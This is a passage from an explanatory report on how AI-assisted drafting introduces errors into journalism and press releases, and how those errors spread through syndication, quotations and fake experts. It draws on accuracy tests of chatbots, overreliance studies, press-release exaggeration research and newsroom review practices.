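The researchers then asked which wording would best report a significant result with a medium effect. Among the human participants, 64 percent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6 percent chose the same claim without "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52 percent of the time, on the grounds that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the human participants.

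Rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary, and 50 responses per model is a small sample. Still, the preference fits what ChatGPT's predecessors did with abstracts, and Belem and colleagues' 2026 test of mostly small models also found that rewriting raised a claim's certainty more often than it lowered it. The exaggeration also adds to an existing misunderstanding. If lay readers take an unqualified sentence to mean more than the scientist intended, they will misunderstand more often when a model writes more such sentences.

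### Assistants answering questions about the news

Tests on news rather than science have mostly examined chatbots as a replacement for newspapers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest, which it ran with the BBC, in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. According to DW (2025), the German international broadcaster, which took part, the graders did not know which assistant had produced an answer.

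Forty-five percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and 20 percent of answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini did much worse than the others overall, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers compared with 30 to 37 percent of theirs, but only because so many of its answers had missing or misleading sources. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of their answers.

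Many of the errors came from outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quote, 12 percent had significant problems with it. The BBC had quoted the head of the Unite union on "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" for refuse workers in Birmingham. Perplexity cited the BBC article but put the phrases "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation" inside the quotation marks instead. The meaning is nearly the same, as it was in several fabricated quotations that newspapers have had to retract.

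An earlier BBC round, with answers from December 2024, allows a rough comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent on the BBC's own questions, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent. The rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers. The first used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which makes the improvement a little more impressive. Quotation errors are harder to compare because Nieman Lab reports that 13 percent of the quotes taken from BBC articles in the first round were altered or did not appear in the original, while the later 12 percent is a share of answers.

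The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but they do not seem to have published a second international round. When the EBU called in July 2026 for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45 percent figure from the year before. The call also shows that the graders' employers were campaigning on the subject. The test had no human baseline, such as a reporter answering the same questions in ten minutes.

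The nearest thing to a 2026 update is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by other researchers (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six chatbots over two weeks that February on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC News stories in six languages. Four of them answered more than 90 percent correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6 percent. GPT-5 scored 85 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 percent. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead means little. Without answer options, the best systems scored 11 to 13 percent lower. Even so, these results are a big advance on the roughly 70 to 80 percent that earlier systems had scored on comparable tests.

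Chatbots that had scored between 88 and 96 percent fell to between 19 and 70 percent when the researchers added a subtly false premise to the question. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. Reporters often make this kind of mistake. A reporter who misremembers which minister resigned and asks a chatbot to write about it may get a fluent story about the wrong minister.

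Both tests are indirect evidence about drafts, because the assistants had to find their own sources. Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70 percent of the errors to this step, and a chatbot that had found the right article almost always took the right answer from it. A reporter removes most of that risk by pasting in the council minutes instead of asking a chatbot to research the council. Much of the EBU's 45 percent also consists of missing links or links that did not support the claim, which a news article would not contain in that form. The altered quotations are more relevant, since a reporter who uses a model to condense an interview depends on it to quote accurately. Perplexity reworded the union leader while citing the article that had her actual words.

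### What people miss

The *catch rate* is the share of errors in a draft that checking finds before publication. To measure it properly, a researcher would give editors AI-written news drafts containing a known number of errors and count how many they found. No one seems to have published such an experiment. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares experiments on how people deal with a model's errors, including errors on law school admission questions, numerical estimates and medical scenarios, but these tasks are quite different from editing news.

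*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a writing task. Seventy-seven people, mostly students, used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies. They set a time limit tight enough that participants needed the chatbot's help, which is a fair imitation of a deadline. A browser extension recorded each click, paste and pause, and the researchers compared these records with how much false information ended up in the finished work.

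Participants who let few of the chatbot's errors through tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted. Those who let more through tended to skip that first reading and copy whole sections at a time. Some of them asked the chatbot follow-up questions about a doubtful statement, then accepted it anyway. This matters for journalists because asking a chatbot whether it is sure feels like checking but adds no new evidence. The study found a correlation, so careful reading may not have caused the difference. The careful readers may simply have been better at the tasks.

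Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, studied a small newsroom for 14 weeks. Five journalism students turned published articles into short comic videos with a GPT-4 tool that suggested characters and wrote scripts. A faculty member acted as editor and recorded every problem in the first version of each video and whether the AI tool or the student had introduced it. The tool introduced 11 of the 15 major problems, which meant refilming the whole video, and 15 of the 19 minor ones.

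The students had performed these lines on camera, so they are unlikely to have just skimmed them. One script attributed news to "a little bird", a source that someone trained in journalism should have questioned. When the editor asked why they had kept such phrases, they usually answered, "I guess it seemed OK". Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted poor suggestions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the journalists being new to comic video and treating the tool as the expert.

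The study is not evidence that AI made the videos worse than the students would have made them alone. The students used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos, or 77 percent, and the editor attributed 76 percent of the problems to it. The editor also blamed the tool for any error in a script it had drafted, even if the student should have caught it. Most of the problems involved tone, length and clarity. False facts are a different kind of error and may be easier to catch, since journalists are trained to look for them.

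Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot. Later videos generally needed less work as the students learned to predict what the tool would suggest, but one student's third, fourth and fifth videos still needed complete reshoots.

Showing people the case against the model's answer may also help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which participants estimated which of two answers to a question was right, consulted a model, and then estimated again. Those who also saw model-written arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's guess and were more accurate when the guess was wrong. An editor could similarly ask for the strongest reason to doubt a sentence before approving it. However, the researchers found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. If that held for news drafts, a reviewer who only talked to the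 model would add very little. Reviewers add something when they have evidence that the model lacked, such as a recording or a phone call.

Software can do some of the checking, though the models tested in published work have done poorly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research texts with 145 verified errors. They found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to verify the content. Pixtral-Large, the better of the two, found about two-thirds of the invalid statistics. In an ordinary review, neither model ever noticed that a text had reversed the direction of a trend, an error that in a news story could turn a fall in crime into a rise. Neither is a leading model of 2026, and a stronger one would probably find more errors.

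A writer who relies on software to find mistakes can stop looking for them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes two effects of automation bias. People accept wrong statements that the machine produced, and they overlook problems that it failed to point out. For example, a press officer whose AI proofreader corrects only two commas in a release may assume that the percentages are right.

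There is even less evidence on how much time checking takes, beyond the *Science* press team's account of its trial.

### Tests in which AI help did well

AI-assisted writing has done well in some trials. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research on clinical text in which summaries by models adapted to the task, including GPT-4, were preferable to human summaries for completeness and correctness. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did a writing task, and those with ChatGPT produced better work in less time. They also cite a trial with mixed results, in which ChatGPT made management consultants more productive and improved their ideas. On a difficult problem, however, consultants using it were about 20 percent less likely to reach the right recommendation, because many believed its convincing but mistaken analysis.

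Chatbots can also do better than search engines, which reporters already use for research. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

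Readers' opinions of AI-assisted text are a separate question from its accuracy. For the student newsroom, Wang and colleagues interviewed 42 viewers, who found three of four tool-assisted videos as informative as one by The Washington Post. About 56 percent said they would watch the tool-assisted videos, against 45 percent for a video that another student had made without the tool. That single video, about a local basketball tournament, is a weak control, and the tool-assisted videos had been through an editor.

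There seem to be no published blind comparisons of news text. For academic writing, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites German experiments in which evaluators preferred whichever text was labelled as human, even when the label was false. Without labels, experts and non-experts struggled to tell the texts apart and often rated them as equally good. This suggests that ratings of labelled AI news mostly reflect the label. Blind ratings are also a limited test of accuracy. Readers can't tell that a councillor's age is wrong, so a model that writes well but invents a few details could easily be rated higher.

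### From draft errors to published errors

The quality of the draft and the quality of the checking combine in a simple way:

published errors per article = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)

The audit by Russell and colleagues found errors in 41 percent of AI-labelled articles and 5 percent of human-labelled ones. These figures are close to a measure of the errors that remain after checking, whereas tests of models measure the errors in drafts before checking. A newsroom that adopts a better model changes how many errors its drafts contain, and may unintentionally change the share its checkers miss.

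Suppose an article contains 20 factual claims, any of which may be wrong, and a reporter checks some of them against the source. If checking a claim always reveals any error in it, the catch rate equals the share of claims the reporter checks.

| Draft | Errors in the draft | Claims compared | Catch rate | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 1.0 |
| Newer model, same checking | 2 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.5 |
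| Newer model, lighter checking | 2 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 1.2 |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but the published article contains more of them because the reporter has come to trust the model and checks only eight claims. In general, a cleaner draft leads to more published errors when the share of errors the reporter misses grows by a larger factor than the number of draft errors falls. In this example, the number of draft errors halves, but the share missed rises from 25 to 60 percent, a factor of 2.4.

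Careful newsrooms have the most to lose from checking less carefully. If a desk goes from catching 95 percent of errors to catching 85 percent, three times as many get through, and a model that makes half as many mistakes would not make up for that. At a desk that catches only 20 percent, a ten-point drop would matter much less, and nearly all the benefit of a better model would remain.

It is plausible that people check cleaner drafts less, but the evidence is thin. Muck Rack's surveys found that fewer press officers were revising most of their AI output a year after the first count, but nobody knows whether they were missing more errors. A drop in the share of errors that editors catch can also be harmless. If a new model stops making the mistakes editors always caught, such as naming a dead pope as the current one, only the harder errors remain. The catch rate then falls even though editors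 are just as careful and the number of published errors hasn't changed.

The formula also hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose a draft has three wrong facts and one exaggerated finding, and an editor catches 80 percent of wrong facts but only 10 percent of exaggerations, because catching those requires reading the study. On average, the published article will contain 0.6 wrong facts and 0.9 exaggerations. Models have clearly improved on facts about the news, but there is no comparable evidence of improvement on exaggeration, which editors are also less likely to notice.

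The order of the work also matters, because any errors a model adds after the last check are published. If the careful reporter with the newer model would otherwise publish 0.5 errors per article, a final AI polish that adds 0.3 on average raises the total to 0.8. The chatbot replies left in The Telegraph and Marie Claire Australia show that AI text does get published without a final check.

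## How errors spread from one publication to the next

An error that gets past one outlet's checks often reaches others, because newspapers print a lot of material they did not produce, such as press releases, news agency copy, purchased supplements and emailed comments. Anyone who passes this material on may assume that someone earlier has checked it. These routes existed long before language models, and most of the good measurements of them predate ChatGPT. AI drafting can add more unchecked text at the source.

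### From press release to news story

The best evidence comes from health research, where press releases and news stories can be checked against the published paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 national news stories. They counted as exaggeration any advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the data were only correlational, and claims about people based on research in animals or cells. For example, if a paper said that wine drinking was associated with cancer, a release saying that wine increases the risk counted as exaggerated.

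*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
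| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Multiplying the 2011 rates by the number of stories suggests that 70 to 85 percent of the exaggerated stories followed a release with the same kind of exaggeration. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but far less than critics of the press tend to assume. Press officers share the blame with scientists, who normally approve the releases about their work.

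The result for causal claims was almost identical in both rounds, but the link for advice disappeared in the second. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist sensibly added a warning not to overdo it, the coding counted the warning as exaggerated advice. The other two categories are less open to this problem. The method also could not detect when papers overstated their own findings, because it used the papers as the standard.

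The same group found broadly similar results for press releases from scientific journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), also from this group, reports that causal overstatement in releases fell after the group's 2014 paper came out. The timing is consistent with a response to the criticism but does not prove that the criticism caused the drop.

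All these comparisons are observational, so they can't rule out that some papers are easy to exaggerate and that press officers and journalists overstate them independently. Testing this requires changing the releases and seeing whether the news changes, as Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did in *Claims of causality in health news*.

Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the evidence, such as using "may" or "is associated with" for correlational findings. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink".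 The press offices could refuse the changes. Two researchers who did not know which group each release was in then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed.

News headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of stories when the researchers had tried to align the press release's claims with the evidence, and in 52 percent when they had not. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it came entirely from the releases that got both changes. The difference for the main claims in the body of the story (62 against 60 percent) could easily have been due to chance.

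The trial was a weak test of how strongly press releases affect the news, because press offices had become more careful on their own. Among releases on observational studies, 70 percent of headlines were suitably cautious without the intervention, compared with 76 percent with it. A difference that small could have had little effect on news stories. When the researchers ignored the random groups and compared releases by what they actually said, news headlines matched the evidence in 60 percent of stories if the release's headline did and in 32 percent if it did not. That comparison is again observational, so it cannot rule out the explanation the trial was meant to test. The trial supports the idea that releases shape the news but does not settle how much.

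News stories repeated caveats much less often than claims. When a release included a statement on whether the study could show causation, 20 percent of the news stories had one too, compared with fewer than 1 percent when it did not. In the earlier studies, about four-fifths of the stories that followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim repeated the exaggeration. The measures differ, but a press officer who exaggerates in the first sentence and adds a correct qualification in the sixth should expect most readers to see only the exaggeration.

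Exaggeration also seems to bring press offices little extra coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57 percent of releases with an exaggerated causal claim got news coverage, against 50 percent of the others, a gap that chance could explain. In the trial, 55 percent of releases got coverage, both with and without the researchers' changes. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to be picked up. Still, a press officer who tones down an AI draft probably won't lose much coverage.

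None of these releases were written by a chatbot, so the percentages show that errors can pass from releases into news stories, but not how often they do so now. AI drafts contain the same kinds of errors. In the trial at *Science*, ChatGPT turned a link between childhood weight and schizophrenia into a cause, which is the type of error that news stories repeated most reliably. Reporters who have a model rewrite a release may add to the problem, since models tend to make findings sound more certain when asked to turn them into news. It is unknown whether reporters question releases more or less than they did in 2011.

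Health news may depend on releases more than other news does. Lewis, Williams and colleagues, in *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, examined 2,207 domestic news items from five national newspapers and 402 from radio and television in 2006, covering all subjects. Public relations (PR) influenced health news more than news on any other subject. Overall, 60 percent of newspaper stories and 34 percent of broadcast stories came wholly or mainly from PR material, news agencies or both. The researchers traced 19 percent of the newspaper stories mainly or wholly to PR, a figure that is almost certainly too low because it counts only stories for which they found the original release.

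Much PR material reached newspapers through news agencies. A reporter who would be suspicious of a company's press release may treat agency copy as authoritative, even when it is mostly a rewrite of that release. Sometimes a reporter had both on screen, and the agency's version made the company's story look more newsworthy. The two texts then appear to confirm each other, although both come from the same source.

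Only half the newspaper stories showed any attempt to verify their main source or put it in context, and fewer than one in five did so meaningfully. Workload may explain this, since the national papers had about as many journalists as two decades earlier, producing three times as much copy. These figures are 20 years old and don't directly measure accuracy, since an agency story can be correct. They do show how many stories would have repeated an error if the agency copy or press release had contained one.

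### One text in many papers

*Syndication* supplies one article or supplement to many publications, so an error can spread without anyone rewriting the text. The best-known AI case is the summer reading list that appeared in the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer in May 2025.

The errors began with a freelancer who used AI to write part of a supplement called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer". Its reading list recommended 15 books by real authors, but more than half of the books did not exist, according to Fortune (2025). The top recommendation was a novel Isabel Allende never wrote. The freelancer told 404 Media that he normally checked such material but had failed to this time: "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious" (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*).

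He supplied the text to King Features, a company owned by the magazine publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* reports that King Features prohibited using AI to create content. The freelancer had not disclosed that he had used it. It is unclear who, if anyone, at King Features edited the supplement.

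The newspapers then printed the section. Victor Lim, an executive at the Sun-Times' owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody there had reviewed it and that the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features. He explained in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had wrongly assumed editors had already reviewed the section because the supplier belonged to a newspaper publisher. The Inquirer's staff did not edit the section either. The paper's editor called the use of AI a serious breach of its policies, according to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*.

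The supplier and at least one of its customers had rules against undisclosed AI text, but no one had the job of looking up book titles. A search for any of the invented titles would have exposed the list in seconds. The supplement was also low-stakes filler, which a busy editor is least likely to read closely. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* describes the supplement's other contents as hammock instructions, recipes and smartphone advice.

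Assuming that someone else had checked the text did so much damage because several checks catch far more errors than one. Suppose three desks handle a text in turn, and each independently catches 60 percent of the errors that reach it. Then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent, of the errors survive. If the second and third desks skip the check because they trust the one before, 40 percent survive. If the first desk also relies on someone else, all the errors survive. Passing through more reputable publications makes a text more reliable only if people there check it, though a longer chain looks safer to readers.

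The reading list is one case, and it does not show how much syndicated material is AI-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* has the only count close to measuring this. Russell's team compared the 186,507 articles in its sample with one another and grouped those with very similar text. It found 16,580 such articles in 6,413 groups, or about 2.6 per group (the paper gives an average of 4.16, which does not match its own totals). The AI detector labelled 6.7 percent of the grouped articles AI-generated, compared with 5.2 percent of the whole sample.

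That average combines two very different rates. The AI share was 3.1 percent among exact copies, which the team defined as articles with a similarity score of at least 0.95, and 14.3 percent among near copies, which scored between 0.85 and 0.95. For the average to be 6.7 percent, near copies must make up about a third of the duplicates and more than two-thirds of those labelled AI-generated.

The figure for exact copies is low because the Associated Press supplied roughly a quarter of the duplicates, and most of what it sends out is evidently still written by people. Ordinary syndicated articles contained less AI text than the newspapers' other articles, at least in the summer of 2025.

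The high figure for near copies is harder to interpret. Some newspapers may be having a model reword other outlets' stories, which would be worrying because each rewrite could change a fact. But two newspapers that each gave the same press release to a chatbot would also produce near copies, and so would templates, since alerts for neighbouring counties can be nearly identical without one being copied from the other. Advance Local's weather alerts, for example, appear 404 times among the duplicates, and the detector flagged most of that owner's weather reports.

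The analysis also does not include the order in which the articles appeared, so it cannot identify the original. The team did not check duplicates for errors as a separate group. The analysis probably undercounts copies, because the team downloaded only some of each newspaper's articles. It could easily have missed a printed insert like "Heat Index".

### Quotations and experts from outside

Errors can also enter an article through a source's quotations. Russell's team ran the detector on quotations of at least 50 tokens, or about 35 to 40 words. Of the 30,462 articles with such a quotation, 1,376 had at least one that the detector labelled as AI. The detector had labelled 973 of those articles, about seven in ten, as human-written. These made up 3.4 percent of the human-labelled articles with long quotations. Even if a newsroom perfectly enforced a ban on its reporters using AI, it could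 still publish such quotations.

An article in the Calexico Chronicle, a Californian paper, about a grant for planting trees at schools quotes someone calling the money "an important step forward" towards "healthier, more sustainable learning environments". The reporter probably copied an emailed statement faithfully. If the speaker read and approved the words, the quotation is genuine by the standard for press releases, though empty. Statements that contain checkable claims are the danger. If an official asks a chatbot for a comment and the comment includes an invented percentage, the reporter will quote the official accurately and print a falsehood.

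The 3.4 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because detectors are less reliable on short passages and the team counted even "possibly AI" as AI. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-written quotation in a hundred, about 30 percent of the flagged quotations would be false alarms. The figure also covers only long quotations, and most quotations in news stories are short.

Sometimes there is no official at all. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" presented herself as an art therapist from Cyprus and the expert in residence at Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Waugh counted more than 30 media appearances within a few months, in outlets including Forbes, Vice, Glamour, Netmums and Parade. She advised on home offices, retirement, the colour of a baby's nursery and walls that might calm an anxious dog. In one article she described helping someone "finally feel their grief".

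Press Gazette found no trace of her practice, and her online profiles all led back to the retailer. Press Gazette's analysis suggested that her photograph and much of her output were AI-generated. She did not answer requests to confirm her identity. Qwoted, a service journalists use to find people to quote, removed her.

Some of the 30 appearances are probably syndicated copies rather than separate editors' mistakes, since a Tom's Guide article about morning sunlight seems to have appeared again on Yahoo's health site. Much of the advice may have been harmless or even correct, because a chatbot asked about home offices will mostly repeat common sense. But readers lost their reason to believe it, which was that a qualified person was speaking from experience, and the grieving patient presumably never existed.

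This kind of fraud takes little effort because the checks on experts suit a time when writing a fluent, relevant comment before the deadline took some knowledge and time. Now anyone can send one within minutes. Press Gazette settled the question by looking for the therapist's practice, which any of the publications could have done.

### Publication as a credential

Being published makes it easier to get published again. An editor who receives a pitch from a stranger looks at the stranger's earlier articles, and a reporter who searches for an expert finds her quoted in Forbes. Both treat earlier publication as evidence of credibility, although the earlier outlet may not have checked. An invented person can build a reputation this way that nobody has ever checked.

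Several fake contributors seem to have benefited from the trust that editors place in a record of published work. "Margaux Blanchard" had articles in several well-known publications by the time an editor became suspicious, so later editors could find real bylines under her name. The person who deceived *Science* used the record of Caroline Williams, an established journalist whose work was easy to look up. Editors can place similar trust in an organisation, as they did with King Features and the think tank that supplied columns to the Port St Joe Star.

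The weight editors give to a writer's earlier publications is inferred from such cases. No one appears to have tested it, for instance by sending editors the same pitch with and without a list of past articles. Editors who accept a pitch for its idea alone would have been fooled even without such a list.

A fake contributor's credential tends to outlast the discovery of the fraud, because outlets that catch one often do so quietly. Wired removed its Blanchard story months before Business Insider took down hers, and a public explanation at the time might have led other editors to check their own archives. Even when outlets post a notice, it is not always informative. Tobitt shows a removed Guardian article whose notice says it was taken down "for editorial reasons", which is too vague for another editor to act on.

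### Copies, corrections and chatbots

Correcting one copy of an error usually leaves the others unchanged. When the Sun-Times and the Inquirer removed the reading list from their digital editions, the printed sections were already in readers' homes. The New York Times could correct the quotation it falsely attributed to Pierre Poilievre online, but not in print on page A7. A distribution wire can reissue a press release with a corrected figure, but every article that quoted the old figure stays as it was until someone at that outlet notices and changes it.

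People who know about an error do not always tell the publications that repeated it. Peter Vandermeersch did not warn the editors who had reprinted his false quotations. Qwoted's removal of "Dr Nicolaou" will stop journalists finding her there, but it does not correct the articles that already quote her. Several of these were still online when Waugh exposed her.

No study seems to have measured how many copies of an erroneous article get corrected after the original does. Maier found that, even for their own stories, newspapers corrected fewer than 2 percent of those in which sources had identified factual errors. An outlet that republished someone else's work would have to both hear about the mistake and be willing to fix it. Corrections probably spread best from news agencies, which know who their subscribers are and can send a correction to all of them.

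Websites that use AI to rewrite other outlets' stories are probably the worst at spreading errors. They may have no arrangement with the original publisher, which then has nobody to notify when it corrects a story. They can also add errors to stories that were correct. In November 2026, London News North published an article about a school in Enfield that was to become apartments for older people. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026), citing Press Gazette, reports that the story appeared to come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper, and was about the American town of Enfield, not the London borough.

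Every fact in the original story may have been right. The error came from moving it to a new place, where a reader in north London would have had no reason to doubt it until they wondered which school it was. A correction by Greenwich Time would not have helped, because it had made no mistake. The site that reused the story was one of a group that confused British and American places with the same names, which suggests a fault in the process rather than a single slip.

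Such sites can publish a lot. Geneviève Tremblay, a Quebec "correspondent", was producing several stories a day when she "seemed to be experiencing a glitch", according to Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada*. A human reporter who confused two towns would probably hear about it and stop, but an automated site with no staff reading its stories will keep making the same kind of mistake until someone outside complains.

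Chatbots could spread published errors further, but nobody seems to have measured how often they repeat a known error from a news article, whether planted or already there. The closest evidence is a test on BBC stories by Suzgun and colleagues, in which a chatbot that had found the right article almost always took the right answer from it. If the article contained an error, the chatbot would presumably repeat it just as reliably.

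AI assistants may also be slow to pick up corrections. When the European broadcasters tested them, some answered as if a pope were still alive after his death had been reported worldwide, so they could easily miss a correction at the foot of one article. The assistants tested in 2026 are much better at finding current news, so this may now be less of a problem.

It is also hard to establish that one publication got an error from another, because two writers who make the same false statement may both have asked the same model. A chatbot can give different people similar wrong answers, as Thomas Heerma van Voss found with the plot of his book. An editor who tries to confirm a doubtful claim by finding it in a second newspaper, or by asking a chatbot, may therefore be consulting the same source twice.

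## How newsrooms check AI text, and what rules they have set

Most newsrooms with an AI policy rely on *human review*, in which a person reads AI text, closely or not, and approves it before publication. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) cites an analysis of newsroom guidelines from 17 countries, almost all of which required people to supervise the technology. Requiring an editor's approval doesn't ensure that the editor compares the text with its sources. Researchers have only begun to study what reviewers do.

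### Review in four Norwegian newsrooms

Reisjå and Løvlie studied Norway's main public broadcasters, NRK and TV2, and its largest tabloids, VG and Dagbladet, around the 2025 parliamentary election. Between January and November they held 13 interviews with nine people. They interviewed each newsroom's AI manager before and after the vote, as well as five journalists who worked on the party quizzes, online questionnaires that match voters with parties. They chose an election because newsrooms are probably most careful then, so an error that gets through would probably get through in an ordinary week too. Reisjå was on leave from her job as a journalist at NRK and had once worked at VG, which gave her access but may also have influenced how she interpreted the interviews.

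All four newsrooms had trained their staff and had guidelines that a person should approve AI content before publication. At Dagbladet, reporters also had to know the story they put into the AI system and carefully review everything that came out. But the managers at Dagbladet and VG thought their organisations needed to tolerate more AI errors. "Some mistakes will happen here and there," Dagbladet's manager said. TV2's manager was less tolerant, but he described a loose limit, saying that two or three errors in every story would be unacceptable.

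The quizzes were a hard test of human review because so many voters used them. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. TV2 gave the job to a student intern because its experienced political journalists were busy. She used an internal AI tool built on the parties' programmes and Google's NotebookLM, which showed where in the programmes its answers came from. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong but did not always check answers that looked right, and she attributed four or five errors in the quiz to this.

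Another problem was that one AI-generated question used the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern did not know this, but a colleague who worked as an economics journalist did, and she removed it when she read the draft. Spotting the problem required knowledge of the tax debate, which general scepticism or a check of spelling and grammar could not replace.

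NRK's quiz maker was the most experienced of those interviewed and used AI least. NRK had added more parties and questions than usual because it expected AI to speed up the work. He found that the system made errors, some serious, and that correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the job himself. Giving up the tool left him with "an insane amount of work".

Reisjå and Løvlie argue that newsrooms need experienced journalists to catch AI errors, but that fewer journalists will gain that experience if AI does the work. Their interviews partly support this, because the quiz makers at VG, Dagbladet and TV2 had never made a quiz before and had little background in political journalism. Their claim that skills will decline across whole newsrooms is a prediction that ten months of interviews with nine people could not test.

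As a shortcut, Dagbladet's quiz maker put the same question to two AI systems and checked the facts only where their answers differed. This catches errors that only one system makes but misses errors that both make. His colleagues also read the quiz before publication, but he did not know whether they had used AI to do so.

### What a check costs

The best case for human review comes from a task where the checker already knows the answer. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026), an information scientist at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much time they spend checking AI output. Two of them, Schibsted Media and its newspaper Bergens Tidende, help fund his research centre, and he is preparing a grant application with the third.

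Schibsted also owns VG, which publishes about 200 new articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each article, and a second model checks the suggestions. A journalist then checks those that pass, as does an editor in some newsrooms. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms using this system. Headlines are the easiest kind of AI text to check, because a journalist can compare them with the article.

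Bergens Tidende's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently let AI write them, but AI does write a short version of each finished story, which the reporter and then an editor check. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave Trattner these estimates:

| Task | Time per story |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
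| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes more |

If the editor would also have read a human-written version, the newspaper saves a modest one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across the newsroom. Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and "almost never" for a hallucination. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

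Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She was talking about AI content in general. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, or that a reporter who has just written the story spots them faster. Vold can only count the errors that somebody noticed. The times are estimates, since none of the three organisations had measured them.

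Checking is much slower for someone who did not do the original work. Trattner cites a survey of 1,150 American office workers, who said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but was not. The workers were also estimating, and their documents were longer than a news summary, but the contrast fits what happened in the election quizzes and in the *Science* press team's trial.

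### What surveys leave out

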